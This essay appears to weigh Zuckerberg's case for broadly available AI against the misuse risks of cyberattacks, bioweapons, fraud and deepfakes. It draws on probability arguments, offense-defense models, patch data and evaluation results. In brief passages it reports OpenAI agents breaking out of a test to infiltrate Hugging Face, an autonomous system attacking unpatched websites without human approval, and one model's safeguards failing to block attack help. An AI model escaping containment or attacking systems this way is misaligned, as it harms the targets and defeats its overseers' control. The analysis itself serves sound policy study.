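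The extra power also has to reach the people who need protection. A government with large data centres may defend the electricity grid well but do nothing for a dentist whose patient records are on an old computer. The same power that helps a government find a terrorist can also help it find the organizer of a protest, a danger Zuckerberg himself warns about.

### Why the number of attempts matters

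The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, for revenge, for ransom, because of delusions or just to see what happened. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Even a tiny share of the population could cause disaster in this way if most people had the means.

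If n people each make one independent attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 would-be attackers with a 0.1% chance each, this is about 10%. If AI raised each person's chance to 1%, it would be about 63%, and at 10% each, more than 99.99%.

If access to AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, defenders have to cut the chance of success to a tenth just to restore the original risk. They have to do even more if easier access also persuades more people to try. With 1,000 attackers, each with the original 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%.

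Zuckerberg doubts that many people would try. He says bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is a good argument for expecting few attempts, and anyone who assumes there are hundreds of capable terrorists should explain why they have rarely caused serious harm. But five independent attempts with a 10% chance each would have a 41% chance of at least one success, so a small number of attackers is reassuring only if each attempt remains very difficult.

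The damage a single successful attack can do also matters. Bostrom compares two technologies that a team of five people with moderate skills could use after a year's work. If the result is one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that could kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years without much stronger policing. He doesn't claim that such a technology exists, and he leaves open whether one ever will. But a plan that relies on learning from early attacks is better suited to the bomb than to the disease. Casey Newton makes a similar objection in Platformer.

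### What happens when both sides improve

Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example assumes that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone gets the same tool. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out when this would be true. In their model, a system contains a fixed number of flaws, N. An attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and a defender enough to find D. They search independently, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

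Usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the system has 100 flaws. If each side finds 50 at random, the defender will have found about half of the attacker's 50, leaving the attacker with about 25 that the defender missed. The table shows how this number changes as both sides improve. The last column applies the same formula to a defender who puts in twice the attacker's effort until it has found every flaw.

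| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, defender with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Equal improvement therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Zuckerberg's thought experiment is right about the bottom of the table, where AI finds practically everything. He expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". But people have to get through the dangerous middle rows first. The last column also shows why he wants defenders to have more compute, which makes the dangerous period milder and shorter.

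Garfinkel and Dafoe found another effect that favours the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer that only the attacker knows about. The researchers concluded that the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous, and that defenders would win in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. That may be hard now that AI is helping people write far more code.

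In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice someone still has to write a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install it.

### Cyberattacks and patches in 2025 and 2026

That delay is now the main opportunity for attackers who use AI. On 17 November 2026, Google reported finding a system that reads published patches, works out which flaws they repair and attacks websites that haven't installed them, without a human approving the attacks. Google's researchers had not seen this before, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. In March, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, had written that it did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. On 13 November, the FBI warned about a free AI hacking kit that attackers had used against banks and government departments.

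Defenders are finding flaws faster too. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that in October 2026, a researcher using AI took a week instead of months to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. The discovery supports Zuckerberg's belief that AI will help people repair software, but a cloud company detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patch came out. After the flaws became public, attempts rose into the millions, though nobody has established how many used AI.

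Installing patches is much slower. The Costa Rica News cites industry reports in which the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025, while the median time organizations took to finish installing a patch rose from 32 days to 43. These figures come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how long a typical organization is exposed. Much of the fall in exploitation time may also have happened before attackers had capable AI. Still, a hospital that takes six weeks to install a patch remains vulnerable during that time, even if an AI found the flaw in minutes.

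A personal agent could help with this by updating a family's router the night a patch came out, and a dentist's agent could do the same for the software that holds her patient records. This is the strongest part of Zuckerberg's case for giving security tools to everyone, because no government will look after every small system. Hospitals and factories have a harder problem, since they often have to test an update before installing it on a scanner or a production line.

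AI attackers also have weaknesses. The security company Horizon3 planted decoys, such as fake login details, to see whether attackers would fall for them. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models did so 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Another company, Ensign InfoSecurity, tested ten leading models. All of them broke into its test system, but at least half struggled with later stages of the attack. Both companies sell protection against hackers. Attackers may well train their models to recognize decoys.

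Many attacks need no new flaw. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* describes recent reports of agents that scan for exposed systems and try login details, often succeeding because of basic security gaps. Defenders could close many of those gaps without AI. So far the evidence fits the dangerous middle of the table better than the secure end, but it doesn't show that attackers will keep their advantage.

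### What a laboratory trial found

In biology, tests on a computer and tests at a laboratory bench give very different results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems. Those results don't show what a beginner could do with the models' advice.

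Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model parts of the process of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The rest had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

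The difference is too small to mean anything, and the trial found no significant benefit from AI on any single task among all participants. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model, and those with AI came to see it as less useful over the weeks. These results support Zuckerberg's view that knowledge is not the main obstacle, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

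But it doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

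We can't tell from the trial whether the same ratio would apply to a whole attack. If it did, 100 attackers who each started with a 0.1% chance of succeeding would have about a 13% chance of at least one success, instead of 10%. At the top of the range, the chance would be 23%. That increase would be modest for most crimes but large for a pandemic.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. AI models have improved since the summer of 2025, and people are getting better at using them. The trial also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about someone who already has laboratory training and needs help with only one difficult step. Governments shouldn't treat the trial as proof that a much more capable agent would be safe to give to everyone.

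### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Mass-casualty attacks are rare, but criminals already use AI to harm individuals. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations) of his colleagues. Most fraud victims have much less to lose and nobody to help them investigate. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, including nearly $5 billion lost by people over 60. The figures don't show how much of this crime involved AI.

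AI makes fraud easier and more convincing. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent people emails designed to trick them into clicking a link. Of those who received a personalized email written entirely by AI, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% clicked on a generic email. A criminal who once had time to write ten careful emails a day can now send thousands, so AI increases both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

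Zuckerberg's plan could help here, because an agent that answered an elderly man's phone could check whether the caller was really from his bank. But the agent has to be right every time, and a criminal who fails can try someone else. The people who lose the most to fraud may also be among the last to set up an agent.

The balance of power protects people least from sexual deepfakes. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress women in photos posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after governments objected. Teenagers also make sexual deepfakes of people they know. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, about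 one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

Zuckerberg expects people with competing interests to check one another. This works between two companies because each can respond to what the other does. But a 14-year-old girl isn't competing with the boy who made a fake nude of her, and using her own agent to make one of him would only create a second victim. Her agent could find copies of the image and demand their removal. A 2025 US law requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but her whole class may have seen the image by then.

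A limit on the boy's agent would have protected her much better than an agent of her own. It would also barely affect other users, since hardly anyone has a good reason to digitally undress a stranger in a photo. Some people could still use an open model with no limits, but each extra step would deter some of the teenagers who do this on impulse.

### What a few months' delay gives defenders

Companies can set limits on the models they run themselves, but they lose most of that control once someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In AISI's internal tests of models released during most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

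The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. On those, an open model released in June 2026, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models from February. The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks on a network, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the long tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

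Open models were also cheaper. One long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with the closed models.

The delay gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the best closed models. Suppose a bank uses a new closed model to find a flaw in widely used software on the day the model comes out, and the software's maker publishes a patch a month later. The median time to install a patch is 43 days, so half of all organizations would have installed it by about day 73. An open model that could find the same flaw might appear around day 120. The slower half would have another six or seven weeks to install the patch, though some never would.

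The gap may not stay this size. AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large improvements that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later British and American test, Kimi K3, then the strongest open model, was still well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

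Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government early checkpoints would allow defenders more time before a public release. But if Meta caught up with the leading labs and published its best model, attackers would get that capability with no delay. He has promised to release only "some" open models, so Meta could keep the most dangerous capabilities out of them, though someone at Meta would again have to decide what the public may have.

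### Who would hold a restricted capability

Restricting a capability leaves it with companies and officials, who gain power over everyone else and can also misuse it or lose control of it. Deciding whether to restrict it therefore means choosing between holders who pose different risks.

| Arrangement | Who can use the capability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody can monitor it or take it back |
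| Hosted for everyone, with limits | Every customer | Some harmful users get past limits that the company sets alone |
| Selected defenders first | Organizations that the lab or government chooses | Those left out stay exposed, and the chosen ones gain an advantage |
| Labs and government only | Lab staff and officials | Abuse or accidents that outsiders may not discover |

Platformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the third arrangement for models with strong hacking skills, releasing them first to selected defenders. This makes good use of the delay before open models catch up. But a large bank is much more likely to be selected than a small town's water company, which may need more help.

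Keeping a model inside a lab doesn't make it safe either. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its security. This supports his case, because if only the labs had had capable models, Hugging Face would have had to ask for help from companies like the one whose agents had attacked it.

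Restrictions can also require surveillance. Bostrom thinks a civilization able to survive any easily made weapon would need to watch everyone worldwide in real time. Zuckerberg has good reason to fear such a system, because whoever ran it would have almost unlimited power. Bostrom also describes much narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that people don't make it with their own machines. This is very close to Zuckerberg's preference for controlling materials, and it would affect few people outside laboratories.

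Hacking tools and fake nudes require no similar material, so any limit has to apply to the AI or to the websites and app stores that distribute it. How much people would lose from such a limit depends on how many of them have a good use for the capability. Blocking all searches for software flaws would stop the dentist's agent from protecting her patients, while blocking fake nudes of real people would prevent almost no legitimate use.
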